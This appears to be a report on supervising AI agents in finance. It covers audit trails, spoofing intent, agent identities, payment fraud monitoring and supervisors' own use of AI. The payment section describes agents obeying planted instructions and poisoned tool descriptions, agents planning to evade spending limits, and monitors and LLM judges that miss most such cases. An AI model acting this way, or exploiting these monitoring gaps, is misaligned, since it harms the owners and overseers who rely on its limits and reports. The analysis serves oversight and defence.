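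Replaying the decision may not settle the matter, because an agent can act differently on the same input. In a study by Khatchadourian, also included in the survey, decisions were rerun more than 4,700 times. The most advanced models repeated their decisions between 50% and 96% of the time. Small models were almost perfectly repeatable but got only 20% to 42% of the tasks right. If an agent would place a suspicious order in 60% of reruns, a single replay has a 40% chance of not reproducing it, and the firm could present that result as proof of an accident. Five replays have only about a 1% chance (0.4⁵) of never reproducing it. Repeated replays can show that an agent tends to behave in a certain way, but not why it did so on the day in question.

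Testing an agent's behavior after a suspected violation requires the same model the firm used at the time. Companies that host models update them without notice, so the version a firm tested may not be the one it traded with. ESMA wants firms to time-stamp, approve and record every material change to an algorithm, including the retraining of a machine-learning component, but a firm can do this only for changes it knows about. It could ask the vendor for a fixed version and a promise to keep old ones, which would cost money but make later tests possible.

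### The records an investigator would need

Ren and colleagues list ten kinds of record that would make an agent's conduct traceable. The table orders them by how often researchers keep them, from most to least.

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and stated confidence | What the agent claimed at the time |
| Time-stamped inputs | What information had reached it, and from where |
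| Model version and settings | Which software made the decision |
| Messages between agents | Which agent passed on a task or a belief |
| Results over time | Whether the agent's confidence was justified |
| Memory | When it stored a belief, and which orders relied on it |
| Link from order to purpose | What the order was for, and what authorised it |
| Human intervention | Who approved, changed or escalated the order |
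| Outside records | What the broker or exchange recorded |
| Replay on identical inputs | Whether the agent would do the same again |

The survey lists five of these ten items as essential for reconstructing a decision: the inputs, the reasoning, the model version, the link from order to purpose, and any human intervention. No study in the survey recorded all five, and the most complete recorded three. One of these, Alpha Arena, let six models trade real money in crypto markets and recorded their inputs, their reasoning and the justification for each order. It did not record enough about model versions or human intervention.

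This finding describes research, not the practices of banks and trading firms. Most of the studies tested whether agents make money or can be fooled, which doesn't require an audit trail, and Ren and colleagues call their own coding provisional. A bank with a compliance department may well keep more complete records. But if nobody has shown that a complete record works, supervisors have no tested model to require of firms.

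Good records don't guarantee a correct diagnosis, especially when several agents work as a team. On Who&When, a benchmark of failed tasks from outside finance, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%. The benchmark dates from 2025, and newer models may do better. Which agent went wrong often doesn't matter for a fine against the company, but the decisive step matters more for the remedy. If an analyst agent misread a document, the firm should correct how that agent reads documents, because replacing the agent that placed the order wouldn't fix the problem.

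The records also have to last until investigators need them. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk AI systems for at least six months, but algorithmic trading isn't on its list of high-risk uses. SEBI acted against Jane Street almost 18 months after the trading day at the centre of its case, so logs kept for only six months would have been deleted by then. American brokers must store electronic records in a form that nobody can alter, or keep a trail from which the originals can be recovered. Ren and colleagues point out that neither rule settles whether an agent's instructions, memory and reasoning count as records that a firm must keep.

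### Whose intent counts?

American law defines spoofing by the trader's intent to cancel the order before it trades. With conventional software, prosecutors can look for that intent in the design. In the 2015 trial that led to the first criminal conviction for spoofing in the United States, jurors learned that the trader Michael Coscia had commissioned programs that cancelled their large orders once the small order on the other side had traded. The programmer testified against him. If an agent told only to sell at the best possible price arrived at the same tactic, as it might, prosecutors would not have a design that showed intent or a programmer who could testify about it.

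Prosecutors could still look for intent in what people told the agent and in what they did once they knew how it was behaving. An instruction to hit a profit target "whatever it takes" is weak evidence, but an instruction to display orders and then withdraw them is strong. Letting the conduct continue after a warning can also show intent. If an authority tells a firm on Monday that its agent's bids keep disappearing after its sales, the firm can hardly claim it didn't know when the agent does it again on Friday.

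Some rules do not require proof of intent. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation covers orders that give misleading signals even if nobody meant to mislead, though EU law reserves criminal penalties mainly for serious, intentional cases. Many pollution rules go further and hold a company strictly liable, even if it took reasonable care.

Strict liability gives a firm a reason to test its agent before anything goes wrong. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a violation that carries a €1 million fine, and €15,000 of testing would cut that chance to 0.4%. Testing would lower the expected fine from €20,000 to €4,000, saving the firm €16,000, which is more than the testing costs. If the firm is liable only for violations it intends, and it intends none, testing saves it nothing in fines.

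The result depends on how often the authority can trace such violations to the firm. If it can trace only half of them, testing lowers the expected fine by €8,000, which is less than the testing costs. Strict liability can also be unfair to firms that took every sensible precaution, and it may keep small firms from using agents. A negligence rule would spare careful firms, but the authority would then have to decide what counts as careful testing of an agent, and few standards exist.

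### What current guidance covers

On 17 April 2026, US federal banking regulators replaced the model risk guidance that had set the standard since 2011. According to Ren and colleagues, the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which it describes as novel and rapidly evolving. Banks remain liable for what their agents do, but they must use broader risk rules to work out how to test and document those agents. British model risk principles cover AI models that inform business decisions, and Canadian guidelines will do the same from May 2027.

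According to ESMA's briefing, a firm that buys or rents an algorithm remains solely responsible for following the EU's rules on algorithmic trading. Its contract must give it access to test results and records, and the power to stop the algorithm without the vendor's consent. A broker that gives a client direct electronic access to a market is responsible for the client's compliance, and solely responsible if the client isn't a licensed investment firm. If the company in the example traded through such a broker, the authority could turn to the broker even though the algorithm field was blank.

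Responsibility is harder to assign when one firm's algorithm generates an order and another firm executes it. ESMA treats the executing firm as engaged in algorithmic trading. The law firm CMS, in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, finds it unclear how this would work in practice, since the executing firm may know nothing about the logic behind the order. ESMA also expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, but CMS observes that many AI tools may not be explainable. A firm might have to choose a simpler model to meet ESMA's expectation.

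IOSCO's toolkit of May 2026 explicitly covers agentic AI. Regulation Tomorrow describes it as non-binding and says it includes questions supervisors can ask firms about governance, outside suppliers, disclosure and recordkeeping. IOSCO then began surveying firms' practices in some of these areas, according to Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Publishes AI Supervisory Toolkit* (2026). That order suggests supervisors do not yet know which records are normal. None of the texts that Ren and colleagues reviewed prescribes a format for agents' records or a method for examiners to test an agent's account of itself.

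Singapore's central bank consulted until the end of January 2026 on guidelines under which financial institutions would keep an inventory of the AI they use, including agents. In the same month, the country's digital development agency published a voluntary framework for agentic AI. It recommends that an agent have its own identity, which the organisation can tie to a person or department responsible for the agent.

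### Should agents have identities of their own?

One way to identify agents is a registry where whoever deploys an agent enters its name, version and a contact person. Some countries already require firms to register trading algorithms, and a few require approval before use. This works for a program that changes twice a year, but if 10,000 registered agents each changed their model or instructions weekly, the registry would receive 520,000 updates a year, and nobody could check more than a small sample. An entry would also show only what the deployer declared, which may differ from what was running.

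A signed mandate establishes what an agent was allowed to do. The firm uses a cryptographic key to sign a statement of the agent's limits, such as buying up to 1,000 shares of one company before Friday, and a separate program checks every order against it. Ren and colleagues describe a test of a similar design by Gong, Samawi and Medda. An agent with direct access to trading accepted all 36 attempts to make it act without authority, and one with the rules written into its instructions accepted 20. With the separate check, none of the 36 attempts succeeded and all eight legitimate orders went through. The test was small and shows only that the mechanism works. A mandate also can't show that a permitted order was lawful, since a bid within the agent's limits may still be part of a spoofing scheme.

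The third proposal is to link each agent to a legal entity identifier (LEI), the 20-character code that companies already use in financial reporting. A digitally signed version of the code exists, so an agent could prove which company it acts for. This would let an authority find the legal person, which is often the most urgent problem. It would not reveal who owns the company or which of its agents acted, so the proposals complement each other. An authority that could adopt only one should probably choose the LEI, because it builds on an existing register and changes far less often than software.

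The common objection that identifying an agent adds little if the deployer is liable anyway is largely right for trading through a licensed broker. The broker knows its client, ESMA has said who is responsible, and the agent's name would not change who pays the fine. A label on the agent would still help an authority find a fault that the same product causes at, say, 40 firms, each of which sees one odd incident.

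The objection is much weaker where there is no licensed intermediary. An agent that buys data from an unknown server and pays in stablecoins may leave only a wallet address, and a liability rule does little against a deployer nobody can find. Registering agents' identities would raise the chance of tracing a violation, and in the earlier example that chance decided whether testing was worth its cost. But fraudsters won't register their agents voluntarily, so sellers would have to refuse unregistered agents. This would also shut out honest users who lack the paperwork.

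Privacy is the other main objection. If someone's agent used one permanent identifier to buy medicine, book a hotel and donate to a political party, the pharmacy, hotel and party could combine their records and learn a great deal about that person. In markets, rivals who recognised an agent's identifier could predict its next order and trade ahead of it.

EU order records can contain people's national identity numbers, so members of the European exchange Equiduct send short codes with their orders and supply the full identifiers separately, as Equiduct's *Record Keeping Specification* explains. Agents could likewise use a different code for each seller, while a bank or registry kept the key to the codes and disclosed it only to an authority with a legal right to it. Sellers could then no longer use the codes to match their records with one another's. But whoever held the key would have a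 list of everything those agents had bought, which thieves and governments would be tempted to obtain.

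## How well can payment monitors judge purchases made by AI agents?

Payment monitors usually detect when an AI agent spends more than its owner allows, but they rarely detect when a genuine seller overcharges it. In the most detailed test so far, which used simulated purchases, they flagged 90% of overspending cases and 3% of overcharging cases. Many purchases by agents cost less than a cent, so checking each one by hand would cost far more than it could save. These results concern fraud against an agent's owner, and there is much less evidence on owners who use agents to break the law.

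### From mandate to settlement

An agentic payment starts with a mandate, the authority that a person or firm gives the agent in advance. For example, a shopper lets an agent spend up to $120 on running shoes before Friday. The agent finds a pair for $110 and adds it to a cart, and the store replies with a total. If the total is within the mandate, the agent submits the payment and the shopper's bank authorises it, which reserves the money without moving it. The store collects, or captures, the money when it ships the shoes, and the banks then settle with each other. If the shoes never arrive, the shopper can dispute the charge.

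Google's Universal Commerce Protocol authorises payments before capturing them, which gives a monitor two chances to act. It can ask the owner to confirm a doubtful purchase before any money moves. It can also compare the authorised and captured amounts afterwards, so a store that captured $119 after an authorisation for $110 would stand out.

With x402, the stablecoin standard, an agent pays before it receives anything. When it buys a $0.007 weather forecast, an intermediary called a facilitator settles the payment on a blockchain before the server delivers the forecast. Nobody can reverse the payment. Srivastava and Paul (2026) point out in *Agentic Commerce Bench* that a demand for payment before delivery is a warning sign in a store checkout but carries no information under x402, because every seller makes it.

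The Machine Payments Protocol, from the payment companies Stripe and Tempo, adds a spending limit to this kind of fast payment. An agent can authorise the limit once and then make many small payments under it, according to Dune, a blockchain data company.

Most shopping agents use no payment protocol. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) found that 80% of agent orders on its network of merchants went through stores' ordinary web pages in the week of Black Friday, up from 15% in early September. Most of the increase probably comes from Meta's Muse assistant, which appeared in September and places about half of these orders. An agent using these pages fills in the forms as a shopper would, so the store may not know that software is buying.

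### How much agents buy

Agents still account for a tiny share of retail spending. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, reports that Stripe recorded $20 million in agent orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, equal to about 0.05% of the $40 billion it processed in total over the same period a year earlier. Agent orders have grown fast from a low base. Forter, which sells fraud tools, counted 197 times as many as in the 2025 peak season.

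Lack of trust may be holding back purchases by AI agents. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task but only 23% trust it to handle transactions. OpenAI scaled back Instant Checkout, which let people pay merchants inside ChatGPT, about six months after launch, according to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout* (2026). ChatGPT, using OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol, still placed 18% of the agent orders that Forter saw in late November.

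Payments on x402 are numerous but small. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) counted 198.9 million payments on three blockchains since May 2025, worth $52.7 million in total. Daily value has fallen since the early months. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found $44.1 million of payments on Base, the main x402 blockchain, in the 280 days to 23 June 2026, or about $158,000 a day. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found about $21,000 a day on Base in the 30 days to early August. The last two papers used different lists of facilitators, but that is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference.

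Most of these payments are not purchases by agents. Ling and colleagues traced the money and classed 21% of the payments as fictitious, because a wallet paid itself or the money never left a closed group of linked wallets. Another 64% stayed within a linked group that was not completely closed. Only 15% reached anyone outside the payer's linked group. Inflating the number of payments is cheap because facilitators cover the blockchain fees, which came to about $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments.

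Hodge, who works for the blockchain monitoring company TRM, removed self-payments and other doubtful flows, which left $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million in 16 months, appeared to come from agents. Even the upper figure may be too low, because both tests exclude wallets that always pay the same price, as an agent would if it repeatedly bought one service.

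### Why rapid payments look like theft

A thief with a stolen card often tries a few small purchases in quick succession to see whether it works. Banks therefore use velocity rules, which flag too many payments in a short time. If a rule flags more than ten payments in an hour, a research agent that buys 500 pieces of data in an hour at $0.007 each would trigger it while spending only $3.50. A second rule, for payments above $100, would not flag any of these purchases, even if half the sellers were frauds. Hodge describes this as the general problem with x402 payments, which exceed nearly every limit on the number of payments but fall below nearly every limit on their value.

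New wallets cause similar confusion. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports data from the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis showing that the median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A bank might suspect a new personal account that started making payments so soon, but for an agent's wallet it probably means that a developer has funded a task and the agent has begun work.

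Ling and colleagues explain why several other signs of abuse are also unreliable. Identical payment amounts suggest a script in a market where people haggle, but a legitimate agent that pays a fixed price per request also produces them. Many wallets funded from one account suggest that one person controls them, but companies that hold wallets for their customers' agents also fund them this way. Perfectly regular timing is slightly more useful because real demand usually varies, but a legitimate agent may run on a schedule.

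Agents that operate web pages look like the automated scripts that many online stores block. Their orders averaged $218 in Forter's peak-season data, against $98 for direct purchases, and a store that blocks all agents loses these customers. But allowing every agent may also admit thieves running the same software. Some agents now sign their requests to prove which service they come from. This helps stores detect impostors, but someone can still use a stolen card through a genuine agent.

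### What Agentic Commerce Bench tested

Srivastava and Paul built their September 2026 benchmark to study which frauds a monitor can detect and how many honest purchases it flags. They work for Gordon AI, a company with a commercial interest in agent payments, and they wrote both the frauds and the main detectors. The benchmark distinguishes five levels at which someone could observe a payment.

| Level | What one request can show | What a history can show |
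|---|---|---|
| Agent's reasoning | An instruction planted in its input | Repeated plans to evade a limit |
| Payment request | Amount, payee and type of purchase | Speed, rising amounts, split payments |
| Settlement system | Whether the payment went through | Failure rates and delays |
| Seller | Whether the price and payee are as expected | Price changes, reliability and age |
| Owner | Whether the owner authorised this action | Total spending by all its agents |

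No single party sees all five levels. The company hosting an agent may have its reasoning but not the seller's prices for other buyers, while a payment processor may have the prices but not the reasoning. It also shouldn't count against a detector if it misses something that its level does not show. For example, if someone swaps the seller's payment address after the agent has decided to buy, the agent's reasoning will look normal.

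The researchers generated sessions, each a series of actions by one agent, using prices from 1,647 services and failure rates from 1,068 real payments. They tuned the detectors only on honest sessions, allowing the detectors to flag up to 10% for review. They then tested the detectors on 1,821 new honest sessions and on 23 to 46 sessions from each of twenty classes of fraud. The detectors flagged 6.5% of the new honest sessions.

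| Family | Share of fraudulent sessions flagged |
|---|---|
| Breaking a fixed rule | False identity 100%, reused payment key 96%, over the limit 90%, too many rapid payments 11%, swapped payee 6%, purchase outside the permitted area 3% |
| Evading rules through a pattern | Gradually rising amounts 89%, splitting payments 53%, disguising the service 6%, rotating payees 0% |
| Genuine seller taking more | Charging for retries 100%, adding charges step by step 43%, charging some buyers more 6%, delivering a cheaper version 4%, overcharging 3%, invented fee 0% |
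| Agent misled or misbehaving | Planning to evade a limit 72%, acting against its stated intent 59%, obeying a planted instruction 38%, poisoned tool description 35% |

Detection was no better than chance for the eight classes at 6% or below, since flagging sessions at random would have caught about 6.5% of them. One of the eight, delivery of a cheaper version at full price, was a control that no level in the model could reveal. Each class had so few sessions that its score could be off by about 19 percentage points, which is enough to explain the gap between 11% and 6% but not the gap between 90% and 3%.

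The two perfect scores are less impressive than they look. The detectors caught false identities by comparing the name an agent claimed with the one on its account. To catch sellers that charged for retries, they looked for duplicate payments, but this test also flagged 410 of the 411 sessions in which an agent had paid twice by accident. It can therefore detect that money was lost, but not whether anyone took it dishonestly.

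The researchers gave agents' written reasoning to garak, an existing security scanner that looks for attempts to make a model ignore its rules. It detected a standard attempt of that kind but none of the cases in the four classes of misled or misbehaving agents. A language model acting as judge caught 26% of those cases on average but also flagged 13% of honest reasoning. A list of patterns written for payment fraud caught 20% and raised no false alarms on the honest examples, which the researchers had written themselves.

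The results are a useful warning, but they don't show the best that monitors can do. No detector scored the settlement or owner level, and the seller level was only partly covered. Recall also depends on the share of honest sessions the operator is willing to review. Across all classes, it rose from 26% when the limit was 1% to 69% when the limit was 20%. Recall would probably be lower against an attacker who adapted to the detectors.

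### Why overcharging is hard to catch

In the benchmark's overcharging class, the seller has the right name and payment address and delivers what it promised, but charges 15% to 70% more than the quoted price. Identity checks therefore miss the overcharge. Comparing the payment with the quote can flag honest purchases, because their prices also differ from the quote. In the simulated honest traffic, 14.6% of purchases cost more than 1.15 times the quote and 4.8% cost more than 1.45 times.

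Suppose a seller quotes $0.010 and charges $0.013, which is 30% more. A monitor that flagged every price more than 15% above the quote would catch this overcharge, but it would also flag 146 of every 1,000 honest purchases. The detectors' tolerance, fitted to the 10% review limit, was 45%. At that tolerance, they would miss the overcharge and still flag 48 of every 1,000 honest purchases.

The detectors caught only one of the 36 overcharging sessions. If markups were spread evenly between 15% and 70%, nearly half would exceed the 45% tolerance, so the tolerance alone doesn't explain so many misses. The detectors combined several checks into one score for each session, and a high price probably had too little effect on that score. A better-designed monitor might do somewhat better on the same data.

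A larger improvement would need a reference price from outside the transaction. A charge of $0.013 for a forecast is suspicious if 50 other buyers paid $0.010 for it that afternoon, but if they all paid about $0.013, demand has probably pushed up the price. Srivastava and Paul consider the seller's price history the most important unused evidence, because a seller can shift it only by changing the advertised price for everyone. An authorise-first checkout would also help by tying the quote to the order.

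### A dollar to check less than a cent

The median payment in Gordon AI's data was $0.007. If a human review costs $1.00, reviewing a payment of that size costs 143 times its value. Srivastava and Paul chose $1.00 as a conservative assumption. Even at $0.10 per review, running the detectors and absorbing the fraud they missed would cost 1.3 times the total value of the payments.

The size of the payment matters much more. With reviews at $1.00 and the error rates held constant, the total cost falls quickly as payments grow:

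| Median payment | Cost as a multiple of the value protected |
|---|---|
| $0.007 | 7.2 |
| $0.05 | 1.2 |
| $0.50 | 0.30 |
| $5.00 | 0.22 |
| $500 | 0.21 |

The break-even point is near $0.05. Gordon AI's payments came from only six agents, and one agent made 81.6% of them, so the $0.007 median may mostly reflect one customer's habits. Public data still suggest that the median is the right order of magnitude for x402. Chainalysis found that more than 87% of payments on Base were below $0.10, and Jin and colleagues found a mean payment of $0.055.

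A store can afford to have someone check a doubtful retail order, because a $1.00 review adds less than 0.5% to the cost of the average agent order of $218. Case-by-case review is practical for purchases such as shoes and flights, but not for data and computing, which make up most agent payments by number.

### Do speed and volume defeat detection?

The benchmark gives some support to the claim that the speed and volume of agents' payments make violations hard to detect. The detectors flagged only 11% of the sessions with too many rapid payments, and people can't inspect thousands of tiny purchases. But speed matters less when software can refuse a payment before it goes through, and volume can make fraud easier to see once someone adds up the payments.

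A spending limit works however fast an agent pays, because a program enforces it. If an agent's wallet will release no more than $5 a day, a thief who takes control of the agent can steal at most $5 a day, however many payments the thief makes. Ogunsusi (2026), who works at American Express, tested such limits on simulated transactions and attacks in *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity*. The system caught every purchase outside an agent's permitted scope but only 72% of those by compromised agents, which can stay within their limits. Because the attacks were simulated, the perfect score on out-of-scope purchases mainly shows that the program could compare a purchase with a list of permissions.

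Spending limits have to be enforced outside the agent. *ScamWorld* (2026) tested agents on fraudulent websites and found that they went ahead with a payment in 328 of the 1,433 cases where they had voiced a concern about it. Some treated the user's spending limit as approval for unexpected fees. The agents were far more careful with passwords, card details and wallet access, proceeding in only 3 of 360 cases.

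Spending limits cap the loss from overcharging but don't reveal that it happened. If an agent with a $5 daily limit spends all of it at prices 30% too high, its owner loses about $1.15 that day. Few owners would notice or pay anyone to investigate. Yet a seller that did this to 100,000 agents would collect about $115,000 a day in overcharges.

A monitor can detect overcharging more easily across many payments than in a single one. Suppose honest charges average the quoted price, with a standard deviation of 20%. A single charge 30% too high is 1.5 standard deviations above the average, which is unremarkable. Over 400 payments to the same seller, the standard error of the average is 20% / √400 = 1%, so an average markup of 30% would be 30 standard errors above the quoted price. In practice, a rise in demand can lift many honest prices at once, and a seller can raise its charges slowly until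 the higher level looks normal. The monitor would therefore have to compare the seller's prices with its competitors' prices as well as with its own past prices.

With such a monitor, an operator could also wait until a seller or agent had accumulated enough suspicious activity to justify an hour of human review, instead of paying $1.00 to check a single $0.007 purchase. Srivastava and Paul recommend this for agents but don't specify how much evidence should accumulate first. Waiting risks much larger losses under a daily limit of $50,000 than under one of $5.

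Software can also leave fuller records than human shoppers, who rarely write down their reasons for a purchase. The benchmark's detectors caught 72% of agents that planned to evade a limit, relying entirely on the agents' written reasoning. But an agent's explanation can be false, and many developers do not keep good logs. Jin and colleagues collected 377 problem reports from agent software projects, of which 68 concerned missing or misleading logs and monitoring data. One developer asked for an identifier that would connect an agent's request to the signature and the resulting payment. Without it, an investigator with complete logs of all three might be unable to show that they describe the same purchase.

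### When the owner is the offender

All these safeguards depend on the owner wanting to stop the fraud. An owner who breaks the law sets the agent's limits, controls its logs and has no reason to report its payments. Agentic Commerce Bench has no class for dishonest owners, so its detection rates can't be applied to money laundering, sanctions evasion or tax fraud.

An agent's owner can also cheat the seller, for example by letting the agent buy a $900 phone, keeping the phone, and telling the bank that the agent acted without permission. Srivastava and Paul expect such claims to become the main type of fraud wherever buyers can reverse a payment, since there is usually no record of what the owner delegated. A signed mandate would settle the simplest disputes, but not one over whether an instruction to buy "a good phone" covered a $900 model.

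The closest evidence on how owners behave comes from Ling and colleagues' study of artificial payments. In the largest linked group, a funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. The wallets made 31.6 million payments to one recipient, which returned 98% of the money to the funder. Three other wallets made 27 million payments almost entirely to themselves in November 2025 and stopped within two seconds of one another. Both patterns were visible despite the number of payments because the blockchain recorded every payment and the researchers traced where the money went instead of judging payments one at a time.

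This was not a test of how well monitors catch violations, since paying oneself is not always illegal. A company that holds wallets for many customers can produce some of the same patterns, so Ling and colleagues did not call the 64% of payments made within partly closed groups fraudulent.

The same approach might work against deliberate evasion. Suppose a firm wants to pay a sanctioned supplier $20,000 and has its agent send 400,000 payments of 5 cents. Each payment would be too small to trigger any rule based on value, but together they would slightly exceed the average day's x402 traffic on Base last summer, and adding up payments by recipient would expose them. If the supplier spread the money over 10,000 wallets, each would receive $2. An authority would then have to link the wallets, for instance by finding that they forward the money to a common account. If the payments went through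 several card companies instead of a public blockchain, each company might have too few of the records to see the total.

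## Can supervisors keep up by using AI themselves?

AI lets supervisors read more records and sort more alerts than their staff could alone, and many authorities are trying it. But in the most direct survey, only half as many authorities as firms report advanced use of AI. AI can't search data an authority has no power to collect, and someone still has to investigate the cases it finds. For some violations, prevention or a duty to report may be a better use of money than a wider search.

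### How far behind are supervisors?

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, provides the most direct comparison of AI use by firms and supervisors. It surveyed 352 financial firms and 130 central banks and regulators. Forty percent of the firms reported using AI beyond the pilot stage, compared with 20% of the authorities. About half of the firms were at least piloting AI agents. All of these figures are self-reported.

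The gap is smaller for traditional institutions, where most supervisors spend their time. Fintechs (technology-based financial firms) made up 58% of the firms in the survey, and 47% of them reported advanced use, compared with 30% of traditional institutions. Authorities in advanced economies roughly matched the traditional institutions, at 33%, but only 10% of authorities in emerging and developing economies reported advanced use. CGAP's *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion*, a brief from a think tank housed at the World Bank, puts advanced use among firms in those economies at 32%.

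CGAP also reports that 85% of authorities in advanced economies use suptech, against 53% in emerging and developing ones. Its summary gives these percentages for AI-powered suptech, but its main text gives them for suptech of any kind, which could be a simple dashboard. Starling Insights' *Closing the Gap in AI-Powered SupTech* (2026) also uses the broader meaning, which fits the Cambridge results much better, since two thirds of the authorities in advanced economies had not got beyond pilots.

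Simple tools have spread. Wellington and Resch report that 197 authorities in 140 countries use at least one suptech tool, up from 54 authorities in 2022, though some of the increase may come from wider survey coverage. Most of these tools have little to do with finding violations. Central Banking's *Supervisors widely use suptech tools for data collection and validation* describes a survey of 33 supervisors in which 21 used suptech, 20 of them to collect and check data. *Making suptech work* (2025), a Bank for International Settlements working paper, concludes that only a few authorities have moved from pilots to full use.

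Securities regulators mostly want suptech to save time. IOSCO (2026) published its first suptech survey in June, using answers that 49 authorities gave in early 2025. According to Starling Insights' *IOSCO Maps Global SupTech Adoption* (2026), these authorities oversee more than 75% of the world's securities markets by value. Most cited efficiency (92%) and timeliness (80%) as motives, and 86% rated cyber and data security risks as a high or critical barrier. Efficiency does not necessarily lead to more detection, because an authority that processes the same returns in half the time may use the time saved for other work. The answers are also almost two years old, so they are limited evidence of how authorities are responding to AI agents.

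Examiners' time is limited too. US law has long required a full on-site examination of each insured bank every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervised just under 3,000 banks at the end of 2023. Even if all of them were on the 18-month cycle, they would need about 2,000 examinations a year, which the FDIC shares with state regulators. A bank on that cycle that updated an AI agent every week would change it 78 times between examinations. Examiners monitor banks from their offices between visits, but they depend largely on what the banks report.

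Hiring more examiners who understand AI is difficult. CGAP cites a 2024 survey in which nearly 90% of central banks said recruitment had become harder over the previous five years, especially in fields such as IT and data science.

### What authorities' AI does now

Searching for misconduct is the most common use of AI among authorities in the Cambridge survey, but few rely on it yet. Of the 74 authorities for which market surveillance was relevant, 23 were using or piloting AI for it, and only seven had fully deployed it. For sanctions monitoring, 11 of 103 were using or piloting AI, and four had fully deployed it.

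Complaints are a natural place to start with triage because they arrive in large numbers and in no standard form. Wellington and Resch describe a prototype built for a central bank in the Middle East. It accepts complaints in Arabic or English, including scans of handwritten letters. It then extracts the text, identifies the main themes and writes a short summary in both languages. The bank is considering an extension that would match each complaint to a suitable response based on its urgency. Misjudging urgency would matter more than writing a clumsy summary, because a complaint about a large fraud could end up behind 500 about late bank cards.

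CGAP reports that Australia's securities regulator uses AI triage to find illegal investment promotions and unlicensed financial influencers online, and that this has led to takedowns and public warnings.

Amstad describes a FINMA prototype that uses two models to read inspection documents. Document review is a fairly safe use of AI because an inspector can compare a flagged passage with the original in a few minutes. But checking that the models have overlooked nothing would mean reading the whole file.

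Trials of agents are at an earlier stage. A World Bank contribution to the Cambridge report describes authorities in emerging and developing economies that are cautiously working to deploy agents, chatbots and similar tools to analyse complaints and assess supervisory documents for risks. It doesn't name the authorities, but says they had generally been experimenting with AI for six to eight years. Britain's FCA has said only that it is exploring agents for monitoring wholesale markets.

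None of these accounts includes a recall or false-positive rate. In a survey that CGAP cites, 62% of authorities in emerging and developing economies thought suptech had improved their ability to detect and reduce risks, but that is an opinion rather than a measurement. In the Cambridge survey, 63% of authorities found it difficult to measure the value of their AI. The UN's methane programme has published its error rates, but financial supervisors rarely have an independent record of violations to test their tools against.

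Supervisors could at least compare a new tool with the one it would replace. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a large bank that did this with a machine-learning model for its trading business. The new model did not consistently outperform the existing one, and its training data did not represent the data it would process in use. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one.

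### The case for AI that monitors AI

People can't check every step an agent takes. The Financial Stability Board notes that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps and can make a mistake in any of them. If an agent takes 300 steps and each has a 0.1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. A person who spent 30 seconds on each step would need two and a half hours to check a task the agent might finish in minutes.

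The board therefore suggests that firms may need AI to monitor their agents, with staff responding to its alerts. The firm and its staff would remain accountable. It made these suggestions in a consultation draft in June 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) covered the final guidance, which the board issued in October. The guidance is for financial institutions, so the monitoring it recommends is regtech, but supervisors face the same problem with many more agents to watch.

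The draft's most relevant example is a large international bank that monitors more than 80 million signals a day from card payments, transfers and its banking app. The bank built an agent that looks for new fraud patterns, rates how serious they are and proposes rules to stop them. For example, it might detect that several stolen cards made a small purchase at the same online shop before a large one elsewhere, and propose a rule that blocks the second purchase. The bank's fraud analysts review every rule before it takes effect.

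The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and the bank credits it with helping to cut fraud losses by more than 20% in a year. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to the agent. The draft also doesn't report how many legitimate payments the new rules blocked. The agent mostly monitors ordinary customers' payments, so the example is only indirect evidence that AI can supervise other AI.

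It is better evidence on where to place human approval. One rule may apply to millions of payments, so analysts who approve 20 rules a week can control far more activity than analysts who approve payments one at a time, but a mistaken approval does far more damage. A supervisor could copy this arrangement by letting an agent propose new surveillance rules, running each rule on last year's data, and having staff read a sample of the alerts before switching the rule on.

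According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, IOSCO's May 2026 toolkit reports that some of its members are experimenting with AI that assesses other AI systems, which it calls "AI as a judge". In the simulated payment tests, however, a language model acting as judge missed most of the misled or misbehaving agents.

### Weak points in AI supervision

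Access to data limits what any model can do for a supervisor. *High expectation but low integration?* (2026), another paper from the Bank for International Settlements, found that almost half of the supervisors surveyed still had fragmented information systems. If an authority keeps complaints about a bank in one system and its payment reports in another, a model that reads only the complaints can't connect them with the payments. XBRL International's *IOSCO maps the rise of SupTech, and AI’s appetite for good data* (2026) reports that almost 60% of smaller regulators in IOSCO's survey singled out data strategy as a condition for suptech. XBRL International promotes a standard for machine-readable reports, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

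Better software can fix fragmented systems, but it can't give supervisors a legal right to data. The firm or its software vendor holds the records that would show why an agent acted, such as its instructions and memory. If the law lets an authority demand only quarterly accounts, a more capable model can only analyse those accounts more thoroughly.

Staff may also defer to the tool, which researchers call automation bias. If analysts approve 98% of an agent's proposals, the agent may be very good, or the analysts may have stopped reading the proposals. The Financial Stability Board advises firms to investigate when reviewers consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes. A supervisor could go further by secretly adding 20 flawed proposals to the queue over a few months. If analysts reject only eight, they are catching 40% of the flawed proposals, and the supervisor should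 not describe human review as a reliable safeguard.

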